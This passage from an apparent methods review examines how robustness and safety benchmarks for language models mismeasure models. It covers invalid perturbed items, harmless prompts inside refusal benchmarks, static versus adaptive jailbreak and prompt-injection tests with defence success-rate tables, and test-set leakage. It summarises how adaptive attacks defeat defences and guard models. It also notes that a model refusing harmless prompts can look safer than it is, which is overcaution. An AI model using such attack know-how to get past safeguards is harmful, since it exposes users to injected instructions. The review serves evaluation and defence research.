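Human labels cost money, so many toolkits instead use a threshold, such as a minimum similarity between the original and altered text. Chen and colleagues argue that no single threshold suits every kind of alteration. A review with "chancs" for "chances" and "takke" for "take" may fall below the threshold because it looks unnatural, even though its meaning is intact and a hurried user would type it that way. A limit on the share of changed words can accept an alteration that reverses the meaning. Changing "love" to "hate" in the 22-word "I love the way" sentence alters only 4.5% of the words, which is within AdvGLUE's limit of 15%.

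Chen and colleagues' own remedy keeps all the items but gives less weight to the heavily altered ones, which are more likely to be invalid. They measure a model's score at several degrees of alteration, call these scores θ₁ to θₙ from the heaviest to the lightest, and combine them step by step:

V₁ = θ₁, and then Vₜ = β · Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · θₜ

With β = 0.5, the lightest degree supplies half of the final score. In one of their tests of RoBERTa, an item counted as right only if the model withstood every alteration tried on it. The score was 35.5% at the lightest degree, 13.5% at the next and close to zero at the five heavier ones. The weighted result is 21.4%, compared with a plain average of 7.4%. (Chen and colleagues write that a smaller β emphasises heavy alterations. In this formula it does the reverse.)

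The method makes the final figure depend less on garbled text, but it doesn't reduce the effect of light alterations that reverse the label. A one-word change from "love" to "hate" would be among the items with the most weight, so someone still has to read the lightly altered prompts.

### An attack success rate that checks the label

Gupta and colleagues revise the attack success rate (ASR) to account for validity. They count an attack as successful only if the model answers the altered prompt incorrectly, the true label is unchanged, and a detector has not flagged the prompt as an attack. The denominator is still the number of items that the model got right on the base prompt. A detector that flagged everything would bring this rate to zero, so they also report how often theirs flagged unaltered text. It flagged 6.61% of unaltered items in MNLI and 0.83% in AG News, a news classification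 dataset.

They applied five attack methods to the 19 models they had tuned, then asked GPT-4 for the true label of each altered item. On MNLI, the share of attacked items whose true label changed (the label-altering rate) averaged about 40% for three of the methods. It was higher for a fourth and lower for DeepWordBug, which edits characters instead of replacing words. On AG News, the rates ranged from 11% to 32%, perhaps because changing one word seldom turns a sports story into a business story.

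When TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, was used on GPT2-XL, the usual attack success rate on MNLI was 94.9% and the revised rate was 6%. This drop has two causes, so it doesn't show that nearly all of the apparent successes were invalid.

One cause of the drop in ASR is changed labels. TextFooler is one of three methods that alter the label about 40% of the time on average. If that average holds for GPT2-XL, checking labels alone would lower the ASR from 94.9% to roughly 55%. The detector would then account for the remaining drop of about 49 points. Gupta and colleagues had trained it on TextFooler's alterations of the training data, so it was tested on a method it had been trained to detect. It also worked on methods absent from its training, catching 40% to 84% of their valid alterations on MNLI, though it missed most of those from one method. However, none of the attacks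 was designed to evade the detector.

The split depends on the order of the checks, since the detector presumably also flags many items with changed labels. Still, the figure near 55% measures how often a valid alteration fools GPT2-XL, while the 6% describes GPT2-XL together with a detector tuned to the attack. It would be better to publish both figures separately.

These rates are also rough. Each comes from a sample of 100 items, so a rate of 40% for a single model is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. Gupta and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of one of the paper's authors and estimate that GPT-4 is wrong 10% to 20% of the time. The author could not label 35 of the 100 MNLI items altered by TextFooler, because the text made no sense or two labels fitted equally well. GPT-4 agreed with the author on 80% of the other 65, so the two gave the same label to only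 52 of the 100 items.

These errors can distort the results in both directions. A nonsensical item can count as a valid attack if GPT-4 gives it its old label, and the label-altering rate rises when GPT-4 mislabels an item whose answer never changed. Even among unaltered MNLI items, a labeller who matched the AdvGLUE workers' majority vote would find "changed" labels in about 15%. The 40% is therefore probably too high as an estimate of changed labels alone. The evidence that many of these alterations are unusable does not depend on GPT-4, because one reader found 35% of TextFooler's MNLI items impossible to label.

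### Harmful prompts that break no rule

A refusal benchmark has no answer labels, but it similarly assumes that a model does something wrong if it complies with any base prompt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested that assumption on 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues published in 2024. There are ten prompts for each of 16 kinds of forbidden use, which were drawn from the usage policies of five large companies.

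Chu and colleagues had sent each prompt once, unaltered, before trying any jailbreaks. The prompts "succeeded" 31% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% of the time against Vicuna 7B. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%. Such high rates don't prove that the prompts are at fault, because the models could be unsafe or the judge could be wrong about the responses. Reading the prompts is more informative. The adult content prompts include a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. A helpful answer to either wouldn't violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

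Chouldechova and colleagues then compared each of the ten prompts on political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force when Chu and colleagues ran their study. That version forbade political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Complying with one prompt, which asks how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, would clearly violate the policy. Seven prompts were borderline, and complying with the other two would clearly not violate it.

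Most of the borderline prompts ask whether the model can do something but omit the details it would need to do it. One example is "Can you assist in building an AI system for political lobbying?" A model that says yes and lists some general steps hasn't built such a system, but the policy also uses the word "facilitate", so whether the response breaks the policy depends on how one reads that word.

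Llama 3 refused the one clear violation and either answered the other nine prompts or asked for more details. If a judge counted every reply except a refusal as a success, the ASR for this category would be 90%, but it is zero on the only prompt that clearly tests the policy. One prompt is far too few, so neither figure is a good measure of how Llama 3 handles political requests.

Harmless prompts can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's prompts are harmless and models A and B answer all of them, but A complies with 10% of the truly harmful prompts and B with 20%. Their reported ASRs are 37% and 44%, even though B complies with harmful prompts twice as often as A. If a third model complies with 20% of the harmful prompts but refuses all the harmless ones, its ASR is 14%, so it appears much safer than the other two even though it is no safer than B.

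Comparisons between categories are even less reliable. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody adjusts the prompts so that those on adult content are as hard as those on hate speech. A higher ASR on adult content may therefore only mean that its prompts are milder. Their verdicts on the political prompts come from one group's close reading, with written reasons but no measure of agreement, and other readers might reclassify several of the seven borderline cases. That is a good reason to check the label "harmful" with several annotators, as one would check the label "positive" on a film review.

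### A checking procedure

A tester can combine the useful parts of these studies into four steps, which apply to both families of benchmark.

1. **Relabel the items blind.** Several people who did not make the alterations label a random sample, or the whole set if it is small. They see neither the original labels nor any model's answers. Unaltered base prompts should be mixed in, to show how often the annotators depart from the official label when nothing has changed. Annotators also need a "cannot tell" option, since Gupta and colleagues' reader would have used it on a third of the TextFooler items. For a harmful prompt, they name the clause of a dated policy that a compliant answer would break.
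2. **Publish the agreement before removing anything.** Kappa for the altered items and for the base prompts should appear side by side, because kappa after filtering is high partly by construction.
3. **Fix the exclusion rule before running the models.** AdvGLUE's rule of four votes out of five is a reasonable one. A tester who looks for bad items only among a model's failures will excuse some of them and never question a lucky pass, so the score can only go up.
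4. **Report the score with and without the disputed items.** A tester who drops an altered prompt must also drop its base prompt, or the clean score and the altered score will describe different sets.

Suppose annotators relabel 200 altered reviews. They confirm the old label on 150, agree on a new one for 20 and cannot agree on 30. A model's results might then look like this:

| Items counted | Clean score | Score on altered prompts | Performance drop rate |
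|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 92.0% | 75.0% | 0.18 |
| Without the 20 changed labels | 92.2% | 81.7% | 0.11 |
| Only the 150 confirmed labels | 94.0% | 90.0% | 0.04 |

A benchmark that did no checking would publish the result in the first row. The other two rows differ only because of the 30 disputed items. These may include the hardest fair questions in the set as well as nonsense, so neither row is simply the right one. Testers comparing two models can check whether the same model scores higher in both of those rows. If the order changes, the ranking depends on items whose answers people could not agree on.

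## Fixed test sets and tests that adapt to the model

A fixed test set can make a model look more robust than it is, even if every item is valid. If a model refuses all 1,000 harmful prompts in the set, the test shows only that it resists those prompts. An attacker will keep rewording a request until something works or they run out of time or money, so a claim of adversarial robustness must hold for the worst prompt they could find.

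Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define this worst case as:

δ*(x) = the largest value of d(f(x), f(x̃)) for any x̃ in C(x)

Here x is the base prompt, f is the model, d measures how much the output changes, and C(x) is the set of altered prompts x̃ that the attacker may use. Nobody can try every prompt in C(x), so an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case, δ*(x), and a later tester may find a worse prompt. An upper bound would need a mathematical proof, and the known proof methods scale badly to large language models.

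In earlier research on image classifiers, C(x) had a natural limit, such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers almost always let an attacker send a language model any text. They therefore have to limit the attacker's resources, such as queries, computing time or hours of human work, and state those limits so that others can check a claim of adversarial robustness.

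### Defences tested both ways

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran static and adaptive tests side by side, which makes their results easier to compare.

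In a prompt injection, somebody hides an instruction in material, such as an email or a web page, that a model will read while working for a user. The attack succeeds if the model follows the instruction. He et al. tested seven defences on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses simulated tools for office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The static test had 420 cases and five families of fixed attacks. The adaptive test had 40 cases and six attack methods that revised their prompts based on the defended model's responses.

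The table gives each defence's highest attack success rate (ASR) under any one attack on Qwen3-4B.

| Defence | What it does | Highest static ASR | Highest adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as coming from outside | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Sandwiching | Puts reminders of the task around outside text | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | Screens outside text with a classifier | 31.2% | 57.5% |
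| PIGuard | Screens outside text with a classifier | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| DataSentinel | Uses a hidden secret to detect interference | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| MELON | Compares the run with a hidden second run | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to discount instructions in outside text | 4.5% | 25.0% |

PIGuard does far better than Sandwiching in the static column but much worse in the adaptive column, where attacks succeeded in 20 of 40 cases against PIGuard, compared with 11 against Sandwiching.

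However, the two columns are not directly comparable. He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because the undefended model had already failed them under some static attack, so part of each rise may come from harder cases. Each figure is also the worst of several results, and the worst of six noisy results on 40 cases will tend to look bad even if the defence is no weaker.

A fairer comparison is between each defence and the undefended model on the same cases, averaged over all attacks. In the static test, the PIGuard filter cut the average ASR by nine-tenths, from 33.3% to 3.3%. In the adaptive test, the average was 32.1% without a defence and 33.8% with PIGuard, so the filter had no measurable effect. The choice of cases can't explain this, because using cases that the undefended model had already failed should make any defence look better by comparison. MetaSecAlign did better in the adaptive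 test, where its average ASR was 12.5%, about three-fifths lower than the undefended model's.

The gap was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, where the highest ASR, averaged over the seven defences, rose by 11.5 points, compared with 20.1 on Qwen3-4B. Sandwiching stayed at 10.0% on Llama in both tests. Whether larger models would show a similar gap is an open question. He and colleagues also tested their own defence, RETA, whose highest adaptive ASR on Qwen3-4B was 7.5%, or three cases in 40. That is a good result against six attack methods, but it is only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR, and a test by people with no stake in RETA would be more convincing.

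### Items built from another model's failures

Testers who adapt prompts to one model often save the ones that made it fail and publish them as a benchmark. The benchmark is then a fixed test for every later model, and it is unusually hard for the original model and for others that make similar mistakes.

Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 valid candidate items and keeps the 200 that an older model, A, gets wrong. Model B comes from another developer and is exactly as accurate as A on the full 1,000. Model C is a later version of A and is more accurate than either, but it still makes many of A's mistakes.

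| Model | Wrong on all 1,000 | Of these, also wrong for A | Score on all 1,000 | Score on the 200 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 200 | 80% | 0% |
| B | 200 | 80 | 80% | 60% |
| C | 150 | 120 | 85% | 40% |

C is the best model on the full pool, but it scores 20 points below B on the benchmark. B ranks first only because its mistakes differ from A's.

AdvGLUE has this problem by design. Its three filter models, all versions of BERT and RoBERTa, failed every item outside the exempt 35%, so none of them could score more than about 35% on the test set. ELECTRA's average of 41.69 is above that ceiling, but this alone doesn't show that it is more robust than RoBERTa. Using three filter models instead of one only partly reduces the bias, because RoBERTa is closely related to BERT and the remaining items probably still favour models with different weaknesses.

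Crowd workers wrote ANLI, a set of items on inference between sentences, over several rounds, trying each time to fool a current model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied ANLI and AdversarialQA, a similar set of reading questions. Items collected against stronger models were harder for models in general, but they disproportionately lowered the score of the model used to collect them. They also filtered ordinary test sets with each of 18 models, removing the items that were easy for that model, and again stronger models produced harder sets. Building items from a model's failures is therefore a good way to make a test harder, but a ranking that includes that model or its close relatives is hard to trust.

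Testers can leave those models out of the ranking or write prompts without targeting a particular model. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, used the second approach for its *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which counted harmful responses to 1,000 prompts. Its ten red-teamers, people employed to make models misbehave, wrote 91.5% of the prompts without targeting any model, and a colleague who had seen no model responses chose which to keep. Some bias may remain because the red-teamers had practiced mostly on Llama 2 13B Chat, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Scale acknowledges that this could hurt those models, if the attacks fit their weaknesses, or help them, if their developers had trained them on similar attacks.

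### What static tests are good for

Failing a static test is good evidence that a model is weak, because a failure on a fixed prompt is as real as any other, but passing is poor evidence of strength. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) rely on this asymmetry in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They tested flagship models from four developers for the research organisation FAR.AI in June and July 2026, and say that the first version of their standard describes only "a minimal level of resilience against static attacks".

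They assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 known jailbreak techniques. A program combined techniques at random for 1,000 of these, and one experienced red-teamer specified the other 500. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They first tested every attack on eight requests in each domain. Attacks that succeeded on at least half were then tested on 24 new requests, and those that passed that round were tested on the full set of 72. An attack counted as "universal" if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

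| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because they require too many queries. The first stage alone takes 60,000 test cases per model (1,500 attacks on 40 requests), and an adaptive search with 200 queries per test case would take 12 million queries. Fixed prompts also make the test the same for every model, and anyone who has the prompts can rerun it on the next version. From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the number of universal attacks that Timm and colleagues found in biology with the expert's set fell from ten to zero, while the other four domains stayed about as weak or got weaker. A developer would want to know about regressions in other domains before release, and they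 are much harder to spot with tests that change every time.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not rule out working attacks. The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. If one in a thousand worked against a model, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of the more than 100,000 working combinations about 37% of the time. The expert's 500 attacks make it less likely that so many were missed, but an adaptive attacker could also use techniques outside the 67.

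### The tester's skill and budget

Adaptive tests come closer to measuring the worst case, but their results depend as much on the tester as on the model. On AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defences, Spotlighting and Sandwiching, while the benchmark's own static attacks had success rates as low as 1%. A study by He and colleagues based one of its six methods on the same search, with the default settings. That method was the most successful of the six against both defences on Qwen3-4B, but it succeeded only 52.5% of the time against Spotlighting and 27.5% against Sandwiching. Differences in the models and test cases may explain some of the gap between the two studies.

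The choice of method also matters within a single study. On Qwen3-4B, the six adaptive methods had success rates between 7.5% and 50.0% against DataSentinel. A tester who ran only the weakest method could have accurately reported 7.5% as the result of an adaptive test.

This is difficult partly because automated attacks on language models are not very reliable. With image classifiers, a tester could check an evaluation by removing all limits on the attack. If the attack still failed, the test was faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check does not work for language models, because even unlimited attacks on them often fail without a lot of manual work. A low adaptive ASR can therefore mean either a strong defence or a poor search. People often do better than programs, but they vary in ability and are expensive. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants,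 which few research groups could repeat for every new defence.

The attacker's skill also affects the results of static tests. The expert's 500 attacks in the AI Security Leaderboard were fixed prompts, not optimised for any one model, and 77% of them were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. But the two sets showed much the same weak points, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their average success rates across ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini. A static test that uses random attacks may therefore identify a model's weak areas reasonably well but measure their severity badly.

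Adaptive tests are harder to repeat than static ones because the search may take a different path each time. Commercial models add to the problem because developers update them without notice, as Rando and colleagues observe, and may patch the attacks that a study has reported. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that academic researchers should concentrate on narrower problems, open models and tests that others can reproduce. Nasr and colleagues prioritise attack strength, and warn that their own figures are not necessarily comparable across defences. Attack strength should probably come first when testing whether a defence works, because a result from a weak attack will be misleading even if others can reproduce it. However, a strong attack is of little use for ranking models if researchers cannot apply it equally to all of them.

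### Collecting new items against current models

One way to keep a test set from going out of date is to keep adding new items. *Dynabench* (2021) describes an online platform on which people try to write items that a live model answers incorrectly. Collection happens in rounds, each starting with the best models available at the time. Researchers can use the items to test models and to train better ones.

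Rounds take more human effort as models improve. In ANLI's later rounds, fewer than one in ten of the workers' attempts produced a confirmed model error. In "Beat the AI", a similar project, people took longer to produce each valid item when the model was stronger, and human performance on the items fell. The drop in human performance is a warning sign, because items that people also get wrong may be unfair rather than hard.

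Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analyse a process in which researchers alternate between collecting items and fitting a new model to them. They prove that the model improves at first but that progress can stall after only three rounds. A more complicated design, in which the rounds depend on each other in a hierarchy, guarantees more progress. These results give reason to doubt that simply adding rounds will make a model robust. They do not show that the collected items stop being useful as tests, because they concern how good the trained models become.

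New rounds also do not remove selection bias, since each one is hardest for the model it targeted. Scores from different rounds are not comparable either. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for robots and similar systems, recommends frozen snapshots alongside a changing bank of items. A model's score on a dated snapshot can still be interpreted after the bank changes.

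### Reporting adaptive results as a curve

A single adaptive ASR hides how much effort it took. If testers agreed on a standard set of attack methods and reported the ASR at several budgets, readers could compare defences at the budget that matters to them. Two imaginary defences might give these results:

| Queries allowed per case | ASR against defence X | ASR against defence Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 12% |
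| 100 | 20% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 18% |

X would look more robust than Y in a test that stopped at 10 queries, but less robust in one that went on to 1,000. X's curve is still climbing steeply at the end, so 55% is not its worst case. Y's has nearly levelled off, which could mean that Y is robust or that the search method can't find the attacks that would still work.

Published results include some of the data needed for such a curve. He and colleagues list budgets of 80 to 260 queries per case for four of their six methods. They also report that successful attacks on Qwen3-4B took a median of 19 iterations against RETA and 11 against MetaSecAlign. But what counts as an iteration differs by method, and they do not give the ASR at each budget. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal attack by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates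 assume the attacker already has Timm and colleagues' software, so the ratio between them is more informative than either figure.

Nasr and colleagues might object that the cost of an attack is irrelevant. They assume an attacker with large resources because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they don't count it as secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. This standard is sensible for the most dangerous uses. A company protecting a shopping assistant may be satisfied if an attack costs more than the attacker could gain, and a curve of attack success against budget would serve both purposes. A standard budget would still understate the risk from an attacker with a new method, so testers should also report any tailor-made attack that does better.

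### Retiring old sets

Scale AI marked its 1,000-prompt leaderboard as deprecated as of January 2025. Its page gives no reason, so any explanation is a guess. One possible reason is that the test could barely separate the top six models, and newer ones would probably have scored even closer to zero. The eight models on the final list each produced between 8 and 67 highly harmful responses (0.8% to 6.7%). Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first with 8 ± 8, and GPT-4 Turbo ranked sixth with 20 ± 11. Leaked prompts seem a less likely reason, because Scale keeps its leaderboard datasets private to stop developers from training on them.

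The missing reason matters to anyone using the old results. If the test had only become too easy, its scores are still valid, and a new model that fails many of the prompts has a real problem. If Scale found faults in the prompts or the scoring, readers should disregard the scores.

A good retirement notice would state why the test set is being retired and which uses of it are still sound. Testers could also decide in advance when to retire a set, for instance by removing it from the rankings once the margins of error of the five best models overlap. Running a few models on both the old set and its replacement would show how the two scales relate. A set that no longer ranks models still works as a regression test, since it is a useful warning if a new model answers a prompt that every good model has refused for two years.

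## Detecting and preventing leakage of test prompts into training

If a developer has trained a model on a benchmark's prompts, knowingly or not, the model's score on them is poor evidence of how it will handle new ones, because it may have learned the right answers or refusals for those prompts alone. Leakage mainly distorts static tests, because adaptive attackers write new prompts. However, the harmful requests they start from often come from public lists.

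### Four routes

In the simplest kind of leakage, someone posts a benchmark on the web, a developer copies the page verbatim into the pretraining data, and the model learns the questions and answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test for this on 20 benchmarks and four public base models (models that have had only pretraining). Each model received a few examples from a benchmark and continued the text. Some models wrote out test items that were not in the input, including the question, options and answer.

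Like effective robustness, the performance drop rate (PDR) can rise or fall depending on which items leaked, without any change in how well the model handles new typos. Suppose that without leakage a model would score 80% on base prompts and 60% on altered ones, for a PDR of 0.25. If only the base prompts leak and their score rises to 90%, the PDR rises to 0.33 and the model looks less robust. If only the altered prompts leak and their score rises to 75%, the PDR falls to 0.06.

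Test items can also leak through paraphrases and translations. A model that has learned a reworded question and its answer can often recognise the original. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test items raised its score to GPT-4's level.

The third route is safety tuning on public prompts that the benchmark also uses. A model tuned to refuse the 520 requests in AdvBench may learn to refuse requests phrased like those but still comply when the same requests are reworded. Tuning on one benchmark and testing on another does not always avoid this, because the two may share prompts. JailbreakBench took 45% of its harmful prompts from older collections, including AdvBench, according to *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025).

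Safety tuning can also fit a defence to the attacks in a benchmark. Many automated attacks try to make the model begin its reply with a phrase supplied by the dataset, nearly always one beginning "Sure, here". Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that a defence trained with knowledge of these phrases can do very well against attacks that aim for them and much worse against others. Their example is R2D2, a model trained to resist one such attack. It resists others with the same aim relatively well but remains susceptible to PAIR, which relies less on the phrase.

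Beyer and colleagues also ran a small test of how natural the phrase is for different models. They measured the average loss:

average loss = −(1/n) · [ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂) + … + ln p(tₙ)]

Here t₁ to tₙ are the n tokens (words or parts of words) in the phrase, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to tᵢ given the prompt and the earlier tokens in the phrase. A high loss means the model is very unlikely to write the phrase. The prompt was a harmless request for a blog post about a software library, and the phrase was "Sure, here's a blog post" followed by a restatement of the request.

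The models' losses on the phrase differed, which suggests it didn't suit them all equally. Many versions with extra safety training had extremely high losses, and Beyer and colleagues think this is probably because their training data contained replies in a similar format. This fits the leakage explanation, but it is indirect evidence from a single prompt. Beyer and colleagues trained no models for this test, so it doesn't show how much the training raised any robustness score. To measure that, researchers could tune one copy of a model on prompts from the benchmark's source and another on prompts from elsewhere, then test both copies on prompts from both sources.

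In the fourth route, a developer repeatedly adjusts a defence, tests each version on the same benchmark and keeps the best, so the test prompts influence the final system without entering the training data. Suppose eight versions would each classify 80% of new prompts correctly, and the developer tests them on 50 prompts. The standard error of each result is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 6 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the eight will score about 88% on average. Versions of one system usually make similar mistakes, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it.

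Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report a case of this in *GuardNet*, a small detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections. They score it by F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks and recall R is the share of attacks flagged. They tested at least eight versions on the same 50 in-house prompts, with F1 scores from 0.72 to 0.92. For the final version, raising the threshold for flagging a prompt from 0.5 to 0.65 increased F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. Neves and colleagues warn against choosing a threshold on the test set, but they describe the 50 prompts as both a validation set and a benchmark, so the 0.92 partly reflects how well the threshold fits those prompts.

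### Comparing public prompts with new ones

One way to look for leakage is to compare a system's scores on public and unpublished prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) did this with ten guard models, which classify prompts as safe or unsafe before another model answers them. It used 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones.

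For some models, part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts rather than from how the models handle attacks. Judging by Young's counts for each category, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard model that lets nearly everything through will do much better on the public set. The last two columns of the table give each model's estimated accuracy on harmful prompts alone, based on its published accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts overall. These estimates assume that each model did as well on the 10 new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general. If that is wrong, the last column could be off by up to about 7 points.

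| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Public, harmful only (estimate) | New, harmful only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap of 26 points nearly disappears, because the model missed most harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's gap remains, and leakage is one possible explanation. But the new prompts also differ in style. Young's examples of public prompts ask openly for something harmful, such as a script to hijack a computer. The new prompts often sound like ordinary office requests, and Young wrote them in styles expected to work as attacks. A guard model that had never been trained on a public benchmark might also miss more of the new prompts than of the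 public ones.

Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. For example, a training course for new employees could well include the question "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" Annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89, but a guard model that lets this question through has not clearly made a mistake.

Publication alone doesn't make prompts easy. Across all ten models, the error rate was 57% on a public collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, but ranged from 9% to 28% in JailbreakBench's categories. Young acknowledges that the results cannot prove contamination, and that a change in distribution or overfitting to a style of prompt could also explain the gap.

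*GuardNet* reports that a detector called protectai-v2 scored an F1 of 1.000 on 50 in-house prompts and 0.000 on 200 requests from JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues treat this as evidence of memorisation, but the two sets test different tasks. The in-house set includes prompt injections and jailbreaks, while the JailbreakBench set consists of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in plain language, with no hidden instructions or jailbreak wording.

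The company Protect AI built this detector to find prompt injections. It flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, which is about what it should do when the prompts contain no injections. This result is a good reason not to use it to filter harmful requests, but it is very weak evidence that the detector memorised anything. The perfect score on the first set doesn't establish memorisation either, because those 50 prompts were generated by a language model and may have been easy.

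The 0.000 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of it as the best F1 over a range of thresholds. A threshold low enough to flag all 200 requests would give a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. The detector's figure therefore probably comes from a fixed threshold or an incomplete search. GuardNet's F1 of 0.714 does come from its best threshold on these 200 requests, so it is only slightly better than flagging everything.

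### Detection methods and their blind spots

In an overlap search, testers look for runs of words that a test item shares with the training data. A long match is strong evidence of a verbatim copy, but the search requires access to the data and misses most paraphrases and translations. *HARC* (2026), a paper on a safety-training method, reports that its main training corpus contains no prompts from the attack sets it uses for testing. It also reports that a rival method's training data overlaps with those sets in topic but contains none of their exact prompts. This check is useful, but a model trained on close rewordings of every test prompt could pass it.

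A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's publisher places in its files. Developers can remove any document that contains the code from their training data, and testers can check whether a model can reproduce it. The method depends on the code staying with the test items. If someone copies questions into a forum post without the code, the filter will miss them. A model that reproduces the code was probably trained on at least one file that contained it, but may not have learned the test items.

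Likelihood tests compare a model's average loss, described above, on a test item and on several rewordings of it, or on a whole test set in its published order and in shuffled orders. An unusually low loss on the exact published version suggests that it was in the training data. These tests need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial developers do not provide. They can also give false alarms, since a famous quotation in a test item will have a low loss whether or not the benchmark leaked. Tuning can make a whole style of reply more or less likely, as Beyer and colleagues' test suggests, so comparing raw losses between models is unreliable.

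The continuation test in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* needs only the model's output. If a model writes out a complete unseen test item, the result is very hard to explain without leakage. However, a model can learn an item well enough to answer it without being able to recite it, so a negative result is weak evidence that the data is clean.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which counts every leaked item as wrong but keeps it in the total. Suppose a model answers 850 of 1,000 items correctly, and 190 of those correct answers are among 200 leaked items. Its ordinary score is 85% and its Anti-Hack score is 66%. Removing the leaked items would give 660 out of 800, or 82.5%. The Anti-Hack score is a harsh lower limit because the model would probably have got some of the 200 right without the leak. The 82.5% is a better estimate if the leaked items are about as hard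 as the others. Both figures will be too high if the search missed some leaked items.

Testers can also write items after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. This rules out verbatim leakage if the cutoff is correct, but Angulo and colleagues note that outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's statement of the date. Even then, a new medical question based on a 2019 case report may test whether the model remembers the report. A new word problem may also follow such a common template that the model can solve it without the reasoning the problem is supposed to test.

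Testers can attribute a drop on new items to leakage only if the new items are as hard as the old ones. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI made an early attempt at this for arithmetic with GSM1k, a set of newly commissioned school-level word problems matched in difficulty to GSM8k, an older public set. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time lost little. Matching difficulty by human performance is sensible, but items that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models.

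Published reports seldom discuss controls against test prompts leaking into training. Angulo and colleagues had two coders examine system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Of the 38 documents included, about 5% fully reported their controls against direct leakage, and only about 20% mentioned them at all. The coders often disagreed, so these rates are rough.

### What a drop on reworded items can mean

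Rewording a benchmark seems an easy way to test for memorisation, because a model that has memorised the published wording should do worse when the wording changes. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models this way on nearly 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They used GPT-4o mini to write five new versions of each question and kept the answer options and their order the same.

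Lunardi and colleagues then drew 1,000 random versions of each benchmark, choosing one wording per question, and compared each model's original score with the middle half of its scores on those versions. On MMLU, the original score was above that range for 28 models, within it for 5 and below it for 1. These counts show the direction of the change but not its size, because with thousands of questions a model's scores on the random versions will be very similar, and even a small drop can put it among the 28. The models' ranking hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.9 on every benchmark.

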